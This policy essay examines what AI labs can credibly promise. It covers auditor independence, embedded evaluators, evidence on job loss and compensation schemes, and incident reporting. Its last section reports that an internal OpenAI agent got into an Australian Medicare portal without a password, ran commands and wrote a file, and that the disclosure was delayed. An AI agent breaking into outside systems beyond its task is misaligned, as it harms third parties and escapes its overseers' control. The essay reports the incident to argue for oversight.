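Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, the best of current practice, as the minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Nobody can yet audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4, because the techniques and organizations needed don't exist.

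Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess labs and would benefit from more demand for audits. But they had no commercial reason to admit that the two highest levels are out of reach, so that judgment is fairly believable. It also means no auditor hired by 31 December will be able to rule out deliberate deception by a lab. For now, the main protections against such deception are penalties for lying and employees who are free to speak.

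### The company picks and pays the auditor

An auditor that wants more work from a lab has a reason to judge it leniently, and so does a nonprofit that needs the lab's permission to come back. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's AB 1405 on AI auditors, quotes evaluators as saying, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Rif Saurous, a METR employee, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs.

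Credit rating agencies faced the same temptation before the 2008 financial crisis. Bond sellers paid for the ratings and could shop around for an agency that would give them the rating they wanted.

A simple calculation shows where a government could intervene. Let *V* be the value of an auditor's future work for a lab, and *q* the extra chance of losing that work if the auditor writes a critical report. Let *D* be what the auditor would lose if someone showed that its report was too lenient, and *p* the chance of that happening. Honesty pays if

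*p* × *D* > *q* × *V*

Suppose, with invented figures, that the future work is worth $10 million and a critical report raises the chance of losing it by 30 percentage points. Honesty then costs the auditor an expected $3 million. If exposure would cost $20 million but has a 5% chance of happening, leniency costs an expected $1 million. The government could raise the chance of exposure, *p*, by checking the auditor's work. If *p* were 20%, leniency would cost an expected $4 million, and the auditor would do better to be honest. The government could also reduce *q*, the added risk of losing work after a critical report, to zero by taking the choice of auditor away from the lab.

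### A randomized experiment with pollution auditors

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that tried both remedies in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state required certain polluting plants to have a private firm audit them every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Working with the state's pollution regulator, the economists randomly selected 233 of 473 plants for a new system and left the rest under the old one.

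Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians then repeated the auditors' measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from a better choice of firms.

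The plants' emissions also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely plants differ). Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which the regulator could punish severely once it knew about them. The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements each contributed.

The incentives in AI are similar enough that the experiment is the best available argument against letting labs choose their auditors. But the solution would be harder to copy, because there is no measurement of whether a lab's controls are adequate in the way that a technician can remeasure a chimney and compare the result with a legal limit. Two honest auditors may disagree, as the two researchers who scored companies on the 2023 White House promises often did.

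A government could have a second team repeat part of an audit by rerunning a sample of tests on the same version of the model, inspecting some of the same logs and interviewing a few of the same employees. The government should investigate any disagreement between the two teams, but shouldn't treat it as proof that the first auditor was dishonest.

Random assignment also works better with hundreds of plants and many auditors than with half a dozen labs and a handful of qualified groups. An auditor needs months to understand how a lab works, so drawing a new one every year would waste much of that knowledge. Assigning each auditor for three years before rotating might be a sensible compromise.

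Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool. Anthropic has endorsed the idea. Pooled payment would remove a lab's power over its auditor's fees, but a lab that could still refuse to let the auditor return would keep much of its influence.

### Auditor rules in California and Illinois

Under California's SB 813, an independent verification organization (IVO), an auditor that the state designates as qualified, may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates". It can't accept payment that depends on the results, according to the text on GovBuddy. This rules out a bonus for a favorable report, but the auditor may still want to please the lab so that it gets hired again.

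The state must consider an IVO's expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the company's management when deciding whether to designate it. The state must also create procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, such as for misrepresentations in an audit report or lapses in cybersecurity. Each IVO must report every year to the state agency and the legislature on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding, but the law doesn't require the report to include what the IVO found at any lab.

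AB 1405 applies more widely. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts a covered audit in California will have to register with the state. Mondaq sets out the main rules:

- An auditor can't take a job if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and can't evaluate its own earlier work.
- It can't assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit.
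- It must keep its reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.
- Each report must include the scope, the results, the audit's limitations, the remedies for any faults and whether the company followed its own safety standards.

The 12-month gap is meant to keep former lab employees from judging their own work. It does little about auditors who hope for a job at the lab, so Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period for moves in both directions between labs and auditors. Licensed accountants automatically satisfy some of the independence and reporting rules, but an accounting license doesn't show that someone can assess a dangerous model.

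AB 1405 also covers only audits of controls needed to comply with state law, so it might not cover an audit done solely to satisfy the Joint Commitment. Neither California law requires a lab to have an audit, and SB 813 gives labs only a slight advantage in court for having one.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to have yearly outside audits starting in 2028. The developers still hire their own auditors, so the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment addressed remains.

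### California's accelerated timetable and the November recommendations

Governor Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26 on 18 September 2026, nine days after signing the two California laws. The order brought the IVO criteria forward to May 2027 and sped up the auditor registry, but accounts of the registry's deadline conflict. Mondaq gives 1 May 2027 in one passage and 1 December 2027 in another. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* gives December for key work on the registry. December is more likely, but an auditor planning to register can confirm the date in the order itself.

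The order also asked state agencies and outside experts for recommendations by 16 November. They had to consider whether frontier labs should have IVOs on site, whether IVOs should verify the safety documents labs file with the state, whether models need a tested emergency shutoff, and which loss-of-control incidents labs should report.

Newsom published the results on 18 November. The experts recommended mandatory independent testing under state standards, as well as licenses that the state could revoke if an auditor lacked independence or expertise. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, they also want California to consider having officials assign audits. Assigning audits this way would come closest to the Gujarat reform.

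In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin writes that the plan would give evaluators full access to the people and information they need, and that the state would see their findings unredacted. A lab would have to prove that it complied, rather than an auditor having to prove that it didn't. Wiblin strongly supports the plan but points out that California doesn't yet have enough qualified evaluators to audit every lab in depth.

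The experts suggest a surcharge on the fees labs pay auditors to fund a public computing program, but this could work against the other proposals. A lab required to have an audit would pay the extra amount, but while audits remain voluntary, it would discourage labs from having them.

None of this is law. The legislature could take up the recommendations as early as 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to act quickly. A California law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, unless legislators passed it as an urgent measure or in a special session.

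### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The labs have meanwhile begun voluntarily embedding outside evaluators, as Amodei and Altman promised in September. The evaluators were supposed to have access similar to an employee's. Before the arrangements took shape, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish because they worried about trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

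Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that METR staff had started work. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November) named four assessors. Two of them published descriptions of their own terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

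| Evaluator | Work | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people assess risks, with roughly the access of the lab's own risk assessment teams | METR needs no approval, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them | Two public reports, subject to redactions of confidential information |
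| METR at OpenAI | Looks for misbehavior in the lab's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model earns rewards for success) | To publish assessments |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Spends six weeks on site reviewing the lab's own alignment tests | Findings for the company and the public |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analyzes the inner workings of models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

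METR's team at Anthropic has office space and company computers, but can't see customer data, legally privileged material or, in general, the models' architecture. If METR thinks Anthropic has redacted too much, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted material.

Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights than METR. The company is setting up three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's risk report, is in that tier. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. The top tier adds employee-like access, and so far only METR is in it.

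OpenAI's assessors have less freedom to talk to employees. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

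Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something and how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule keeps rumors out of the reports, but it also gives OpenAI influence over evidence that documents rarely contain, such as a concern that an engineer raised and a manager ignored.

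Employees may already be wary of talking to evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't easily establish who is right. But whatever the reason for the dismissals, evaluators will learn less from interviews if employees are afraid.

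Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's program but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise. That seems right, because assignments limited to particular questions don't give auditors employee-like access. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is closer to what both chief executives promised, though Anthropic, like OpenAI, chose its own evaluator.

Goodfire's independence is even less clear, since its main audience is OpenAI's own staff. Mowshowitz thinks its role resembles contract work, and mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for over $5 billion.

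According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says the assessments also support its commitments under the White House accord. The four assignments mostly concern alignment and safeguards. They leave out much of what a full audit would cover, including whether outsiders could steal the model weights and how the board makes decisions.

### The labs' case for limits, and some answers

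A lab has good reasons not to show an auditor everything. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its staff could accidentally pass one lab's secrets to the other. Anthropic says this is why it withholds model architecture. The METR team at Anthropic also works separately from METR colleagues on other projects with Anthropic, and those colleagues can't see its work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

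Giving auditors access also creates security risks. Details of an unfixed weakness in a model would help attackers, and a spy could bribe or hack anyone who has access. A lab can reduce this risk by giving more sensitive access only to the people who need it. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read certain documents on site under strict confidentiality agreements. An AI system could summarize material too sensitive to share even with them, but the auditors would then have to trust the system.

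A lab can also use staged access as an excuse for never granting more. It should therefore publish what an evaluator has to do to reach the next stage and when it will decide whether to grant that access. If a conclusion depends on something the evaluator couldn't see, the evaluator should withhold the conclusion or explain the gap.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom financial regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is that bank examiners work for the government, so a bank can't replace one it dislikes.

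Redactions need similar rules. An IVO that redacts documents it files under SB 813 has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as security allows, and keep the full version for five years. Labs could do the same in public audit reports. A regulator should receive the unredacted version, because the public can't judge whether a hidden passage would have changed the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues likewise recommend publishing summaries and giving full reports to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, regulators.

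The shortage of auditors is harder to solve. A full audit needs experts in fields from cybersecurity to biology, and most existing auditing groups are small nonprofits. Brundage and colleagues suggest that these groups can combine into teams. Making audits compulsory could attract firms that do little more than fill in forms. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that companies tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only because the law requires it.

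Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit body to supervise auditors, modeled on the one that oversees American accounting firms. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Its inspectors could also repeat part of each auditor's work, as the technicians did in Gujarat. Some precautions will still be hard for any auditor to see.

### Questions to ask about an audit report

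1. Who chose the auditor, who paid, and does the auditor want more work or access from the lab?
2. Which models, computer systems and decisions did the auditor examine, and did they include unreleased models?
3. What did the auditor ask for and not get?
4. Which conclusions rest on the lab's own statements, and which did the auditor check independently?
5. Could the auditor interview any employee in private, and publish what it learned?
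6. Who could remove or change parts of the report, and did they give reasons?
7. What faults did the auditor find, and has anyone outside the lab confirmed that the lab fixed them?
8. When did the auditor finish, and has the lab changed its models or had a serious incident since then?

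## What labs could credibly promise about job loss

Even a sincere lab is limited in what it can credibly promise about job loss, because employers decide whom to hire and dismiss, usually without telling the lab. An auditor with full access to the lab could find out how it contains its test agents, but not how many people have lost work because of its models.

### Fears and evidence

In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 71% of Americans worried that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. Three months earlier, Anthropic's Dario Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports that many graduates now blame AI for their trouble finding work, while economists are less sure that AI is the cause.

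*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) is the best-known evidence on the graduates' side. It used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month and ranked their occupations by how much of the work a language model could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other occupations (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%.

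Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. Employers had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mainly use it to help with their own work.

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, blame remote work instead. They argue that juniors are harder to supervise from a distance and learn more slowly, so companies prefer experienced people. The jobs most suited to remote work are largely those most exposed to AI, so researchers who measure only one factor can attribute the other's effect to it. Using 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements from four countries, Lambert and Schindler found that each kind of exposure alone predicted a fall of about five percentage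 points in juniors' share of new hires by 2025. When they included both, the effect of remote work remained but that of AI mostly disappeared.

The timing also supports them. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. The New York Fed estimates that remote work can explain 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment between 2017–19 and 2022–24.

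Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation with Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations shrank only from about 18 percentage points to 15. It shrank to about 9 points when they allowed for the share of workers in each occupation who had been to college. When they also included remote work and interest rates, it was 8 points, too small to distinguish reliably from zero. Education may explain the gap instead of AI, or AI may affect college-educated occupations more because language models are good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their results don't establish that AI caused the gap.

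General unemployment figures show no sudden jump among graduates alone. Their unemployment rate was 5.6% in the second quarter of 2026, according to New York Fed data quoted in *The Capability Transfer* (2026). The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labor movement, found that unemployment had risen over three years for young people both with and without degrees. Its *Class of 2026* (2026) concludes that AI is probably not behind the weak job market, because young people without degrees are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI.

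These findings are compatible. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, so even a large fall in their employment in some occupations hardly changes the total. Many also found work in less exposed occupations, and employment for the whole age group fell by only 2%. Remote work could have started the decline in junior hiring and AI could have prolonged it, especially since Lambert and Schindler's data stop in 2025 and the payroll gap kept widening into 2026.

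OPB cites one study that seems to point the other way. Among the 21,000 companies studied, those that invested most in AI increased entry-level employment by 12% over two years. But fast-growing companies may buy more of everything, including AI, and they may be taking business from rivals that then hire less.

The job losses have come mainly through reduced hiring rather than dismissals. Graduates who never got an interview can't show that AI was the reason, so a promise to compensate "workers displaced by AI" would probably miss them, even though the evidence of harm is strongest for their group.

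### What a lab controls

A lab has the most control over its own information. It can see what customers use its models for, so it could promise to publish usage by occupation every quarter, separating tasks people hand over to AI from tasks they do with its help. Anthropic already publishes such figures in its Economic Index, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues used them to show where young people's employment had fallen.

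But the index covers only Anthropic's customers, and Anthropic's own model does the classifying. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the March 2025 release left out use through the company's programming interface, which lets businesses build a model into their own software. A joint promise by all the labs would be far more informative if they used the same occupational codes, included business use and let outside researchers check a sample of the classifications.

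A lab also controls when it releases a model, and could promise to warn the government before releasing one that can do most of an occupation's work. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026), which simulates a job market, gives some reason to think early warning would help. When AI workers entered the market, unemployment in the first period was 8.3 percentage points higher than without them. The gap narrowed to 2.9 points as people found new jobs and companies expanded, then widened to 4.5 points by the end. Real employers adopt AI more gradually, so the early shock would probably be smaller.

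It is hard to decide when a lab has to give the warning. A workable trigger might be an outside test in which the model completes 80% of an occupation's common tasks to a professional standard. Without such a test, a lab could stay silent, or it could exaggerate because claiming that a model can replace accountants also helps sell it. Employers might respond to the warning by freezing hiring early, but colleges and labor agencies could still use 60 or 90 days' notice to prepare.

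Labs control how they treat their own staff. A lab could promise to offer retraining or another job before dismissing anyone because of its own models, and to keep hiring a stated number of entry-level workers every year. Outsiders could check the hiring figures. Such a promise would protect few people directly, but it would test whether a company that tells other employers to use AI responsibly does so itself.

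Finally, a lab can promise money, either a fixed sum for retraining or a share of its revenue or profits. Some evidence suggests that retraining can work. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) studied a federal program for Americans who had lost their jobs to foreign trade, and found that those who got its help earned about $50,000 more over the following ten years than similar workers who didn't. But the program also extended unemployment benefits so that workers could afford to spend time in training, and a lab that pays only for an online course shouldn't expect the same result.

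### What labs have offered

The Joint Commitment offers workers nothing specific. The text quoted in Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* doesn't mention employment, wages or retraining, and its reference to "a positive future for the American people" is too vague to hold anyone to.

Individual labs have made some offers. Anthropic started its Economic Futures Program in June 2025 to fund research on AI's economic effects. In September 2025, OpenAI promised to certify 10 million Americans in AI skills by 2030. Its April 2026 policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, suggested a public wealth fund, trials of a shorter working week and taxes that depend less on wages.

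| Offer | Amount | Deadline | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Economic Index | Usage data, no money | No binding schedule | Researchers can use the published data, but Anthropic's model classifies the conversations |
| Anthropic's research grants | Up to $50,000 each at the launch | None | Anthropic chooses who gets them |
| OpenAI's certificates | 10 million people | 2030 | OpenAI sets the tests and counts the certificates |
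| OpenAI's policy paper | Mostly other people's money | None | Legislators would have to adopt the ideas |

OpenAI's certificate pledge is the closest to a checkable promise, because it has a number and a date. But the number counts courses passed, and OpenAI could reach it without anyone getting a job. A better target would be the number of people earning at least their old wage a year after the course, as measured by a state labor agency from payroll records. OpenAI would also benefit from the courses even if the students didn't, because the courses teach people to use AI products.

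The research programs are worth having, but they help workers only if someone acts on the results. OpenAI's policy paper, which has the most ambitious ideas, makes the weakest commitment because the company can't create a public wealth fund or change the tax system. OpenAI could promise to pay into such a fund by a certain date if Congress set one up, and to lobby for the necessary tax.

### The Windfall Clause

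The most developed proposal for sharing profits comes from *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020). AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. A company would owe money once its yearly profit exceeded a set fraction of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. A company might agree while such profits seem unlikely, because the promise costs it almost nothing at that point.

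The share rises with profits, like an income tax. In one illustrative schedule, the company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world product, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. World product is now very roughly $120 trillion, so the first threshold is about $120 billion and the second about $1.2 trillion. A company with a profit of $2 trillion would owe

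1% × $1,080bn + 20% × $800bn = $170.8bn

or about 8.5% of its profit. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $132 billion in 2025. On this schedule it would owe roughly $120 million, which is less than a thousandth of its profit. A lab that makes a loss would owe nothing, however many jobs its models had replaced.

The clause is therefore poorly suited to the job losses of the next few years. It was designed for a world where a few companies earn a large share of all income. The money is also meant to benefit humanity broadly, so laid-off workers in Ohio would have no special claim to it.

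Enforcement is the hardest part. A company could move its profits to an affiliate that never signed, or spend them on data centers so they never appear in its accounts. Its shareholders might sue to stop the payments, although O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American corporate law gives directors enough freedom to make such a promise. Someone would also need the right to sue if the company didn't pay. By then the company might be richer than most governments and able to fight the case for decades.

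Another risk is that a company changes its promise later, as OpenAI did. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, and promised anything beyond the investors' caps to the nonprofit that controlled the company. In 2025 it abolished the caps during a restructuring and gave the nonprofit a stake of about 26% instead. That stake is valuable even if profits stay moderate, but the nonprofit would get a much smaller share of an enormous windfall than under the caps. A company that wants others to rely on such a clause should put the shares or payment rights in an independent trust at the start, so that it can't renegotiate them later.

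### How far 1% of revenue would go

A promise to pay a share of revenue would produce money immediately, and revenue is harder to hide than profit. If Anthropic and OpenAI kept up their reported annualized revenues of about $65 billion and $70 billion for a full year, 1% of the total would be $1.35 billion, or $2,700 each for 500,000 displaced workers.

That $2,700 might pay for a short course, but it would replace less than three weeks of a $50,000 salary. Paying all 500,000 workers half a year's salary would cost $12.5 billion, or about 9% of the two labs' revenue. Amodei's 2025 warning implies far more job losses. If the American unemployment rate rose by six percentage points, about ten million more people would be out of work, and the same $1.35 billion would give them $135 each. The labs would presumably earn much more by then, but their revenue would have to grow 20-fold to bring the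 payment back to $2,700.

A fund of this size could do more for beginners by paying $10,000 each toward the first-year wages of 135,000 young people, in occupations where payroll data show that entry-level employment has fallen. Nobody would have to prove that a particular person had lost a job because of AI. Some employers would claim the money for people they would have hired anyway, so the fund should pay only for hiring above an employer's recent average.

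A lab could promise to pay 1% of its revenue into a trust for affected workers by a stated date each quarter. An outside accountant would certify the amount, and state labor agencies would appoint the trustees. This is much easier to check than a general promise to support them, and the lab wouldn't need to know what its customers did with its models.

### What California's new laws cover

On 30 September 2026, the day after the White House signing, Governor Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act". From 1 July 2027, employers in California may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, according to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026). If they rely "primarily" on one, a person has to corroborate the result using other evidence or the underlying data. The law doesn't define "primarily", so courts will probably have to decide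 what it means.

In California, if software flags an employee as chronically absent but a reviewer finds that she was on protected leave, the employer can't use the software's output against her (National Law Review, *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills*). An employer who dismisses someone mainly on the basis of such output must also give her written notice, and she can ask for a description of the data about her that the system used. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce these rules (National Law Review, *California Passes No Robo Bosses Act*), so a worker's protection doesn't depend on the goodwill of her employer or the lab that made the software.

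However, SB 947 regulates the use of AI to judge employees and does not prevent an employer from replacing them with it. A manager can still dismiss 40 support staff because a chatbot is cheaper, since a human made that decision. The law also doesn't cover hiring. In 2025, Newsom vetoed a broader bill that would have required employers to notify job applicants as well. According to Mondaq's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Have Required Employers To Provide Notice* (2025), he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even harmless tools.

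Even a complete ban on dismissals would leave much of the job loss in place. In the main simulation in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, where AI costs 70% of a human wage, its arrival reduces employment by about 12 people in a market that started with 250 positions. With dismissals banned, it still reduces employment by 5, because AI fills openings that people would otherwise have filled.

A companion law, SB 951, deals directly with the replacement of workers. Large employers in California already have to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. From January 2027, if AI or other automation is a substantial cause of the layoff, the notice must also list the occupations affected, the functions being automated and the type of technology. It must begin with the words "This notice is for a technology displacement", according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions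 For the Workplace* (2026). The state will publish summaries.

These notices should help fill a gap described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951 (Reyes)* (2026), which says policymakers lack reliable data on how automation contributes to layoffs and hiring freezes. But the notices won't cover hiring freezes, and an employer can avoid the embarrassment of citing automation by giving another reason for a layoff. Usage data from the labs would help officials identify companies to question, such as one that reported no automation while its industry was handing whole tasks to AI.

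### Delay, compensation and rights

Many economists would rather compensate people who lose work than slow the technology down. Suppose a tool saves employers $5 billion a year, including the wages of 50,000 people who earned $60,000 each. Delaying it for a year would protect at most $3 billion in wages and give up $5 billion in savings. Without the delay, employers could replace all the lost wages and still be $2 billion better off. Delay could also hurt beginners who keep their jobs. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant raised their productivity by 15% on average, with the largest gains among the least experienced.

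The weakness in this argument is that employers could pay but don't have to. Job losses also come before many of the gains, and workers with rent due next month can't wait for jobs at companies that don't exist yet. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) examines American employment since the late 1970s to explain this delay.

Labor objects that voluntary funds replace rights with charity. A worker can demand a legal benefit and appeal if an official refuses it, but she can only apply to a lab's fund, which the lab can close after a bad quarter or keep for workers who cause it no trouble. Unions have therefore put their effort into legislation. In TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026), Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, praises the new laws for ensuring human oversight and putting "workers first".

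A tax answers most of this objection and also prevents free riding. In the Axios interview, Amodei suggested that 3% of AI companies' revenue might go to the government for redistribution. At the revenues reported for Anthropic and OpenAI, that would raise about $4 billion a year, or $8,100 for each of 500,000 workers. But a tax on labs raises the price of helpful uses of AI along with harmful ones. Charging employers for layoffs would be better targeted. American unemployment insurance already does this to some extent, since employers that lay off more people generally pay higher rates. But charging for layoffs could also make employers more reluctant to hire.

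Statutory benefits can have gaps and can lapse. Recent graduates usually don't qualify for unemployment insurance because they haven't earned enough, and the federal program that Hyman studied stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022, when Congress failed to renew it. A voluntary fund for first jobs could start within months and help people the law now leaves out. It should pay under published rules and let applicants appeal to someone outside the lab. The lab should promise to keep paying until a tax replaces the fund.

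## What labs could credibly promise about control of information

The complaint that AI labs control information covers two concerns. One is that labs keep facts about their own systems from the public, such as what went wrong in a test. The other is that their chatbots influence what people learn about other subjects, since hundreds of millions of people now ask them about politics, health and what to buy.

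The Joint Commitment makes each company responsible for developing its technology "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public", as Common Dreams quotes it, but it doesn't require anyone to report an incident or publish a chatbot's instructions. Labs could promise much more about control of information than about jobs, because they hold the records of their tests and decide how to train their chatbots.

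### How Australia learned about the Medicare break-in

On 18 June 2026, OpenAI was running an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and messages that a minister later gave to the Australian parliament.

The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, and found a way to make the server run its commands without a password. It read parts of internal program files, got a list of files and created a small test file on the server.

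OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. Much of the anger was about the delay. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that his government had heard nothing until 10 September, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

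After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's security team reviewed past training and test runs. By 12 August, 55 days after the break-in, the team had recorded it. The company then took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating and give a detailed account. OpenAI conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

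The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. They confirmed the security hole on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about the break-in on 19 September, and the public heard on 24 September. Anyone else who found the hole could have used it until the portal went offline, so OpenAI's delay prolonged the risk.

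### What a deadline would have changed

The table applies several reporting deadlines to the case, counting from 12 August.

| Deadline | Time allowed | Latest date for a report | Would it have covered this case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| House Democrats' request | 48 hours after detection | 14 August | They made it only in October, and the report would go to Congress |
| EU code of practice, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 17 August | Doubtful, because the agent was internal and the victim was Australian |
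| OpenAI's own targets for public reports | 6 or 12 business days | 20 or 28 August | Officials first discussed them in September |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | 27 August | Almost certainly not, because nobody was hurt |
| What OpenAI did | 29 days | 10 September | |

If OpenAI had emailed by 14 August and Services Australia had reacted as quickly as it did in September, the portal would have gone offline by about 20 August, nearly four weeks earlier. None of these deadlines would have shortened the 55 days before OpenAI noticed, because they all start when the lab discovers an incident. A lab should therefore also promise to review its agents' outside connections within a fixed time, such as seven days. Together with a 48-hour deadline, that review would have alerted Australia by 27 June.

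The definition of a reportable incident matters as much as the reporting deadline. SB 53 gives labs 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the text on CounselStack. Most of the incidents that qualify involve death, injury or a catastrophe. Reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which has to restrict access to those about a lab's internal use of its models. The office's first yearly report to the legislature is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Under this procedure, nobody would have had to tell Services Australia to fix its server.

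The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The voluntary code of practice replaces that phrase with specific timelines, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains. For example, signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Meta, which didn't sign, has only the vaguer duty. To make labs less afraid of reporting, the European Commission has also stated that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cautions that this may not hold in practice.

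House Democrats made the shortest and broadest request, in letters to five labs (dated 29 October by Targeted News Service). The request covers "misalignment" as well as safety incidents, and models very often misbehave in small ways. If the labs had 20,000 such cases a year, Congress would receive about 55 reports a day and would probably miss the important ones.

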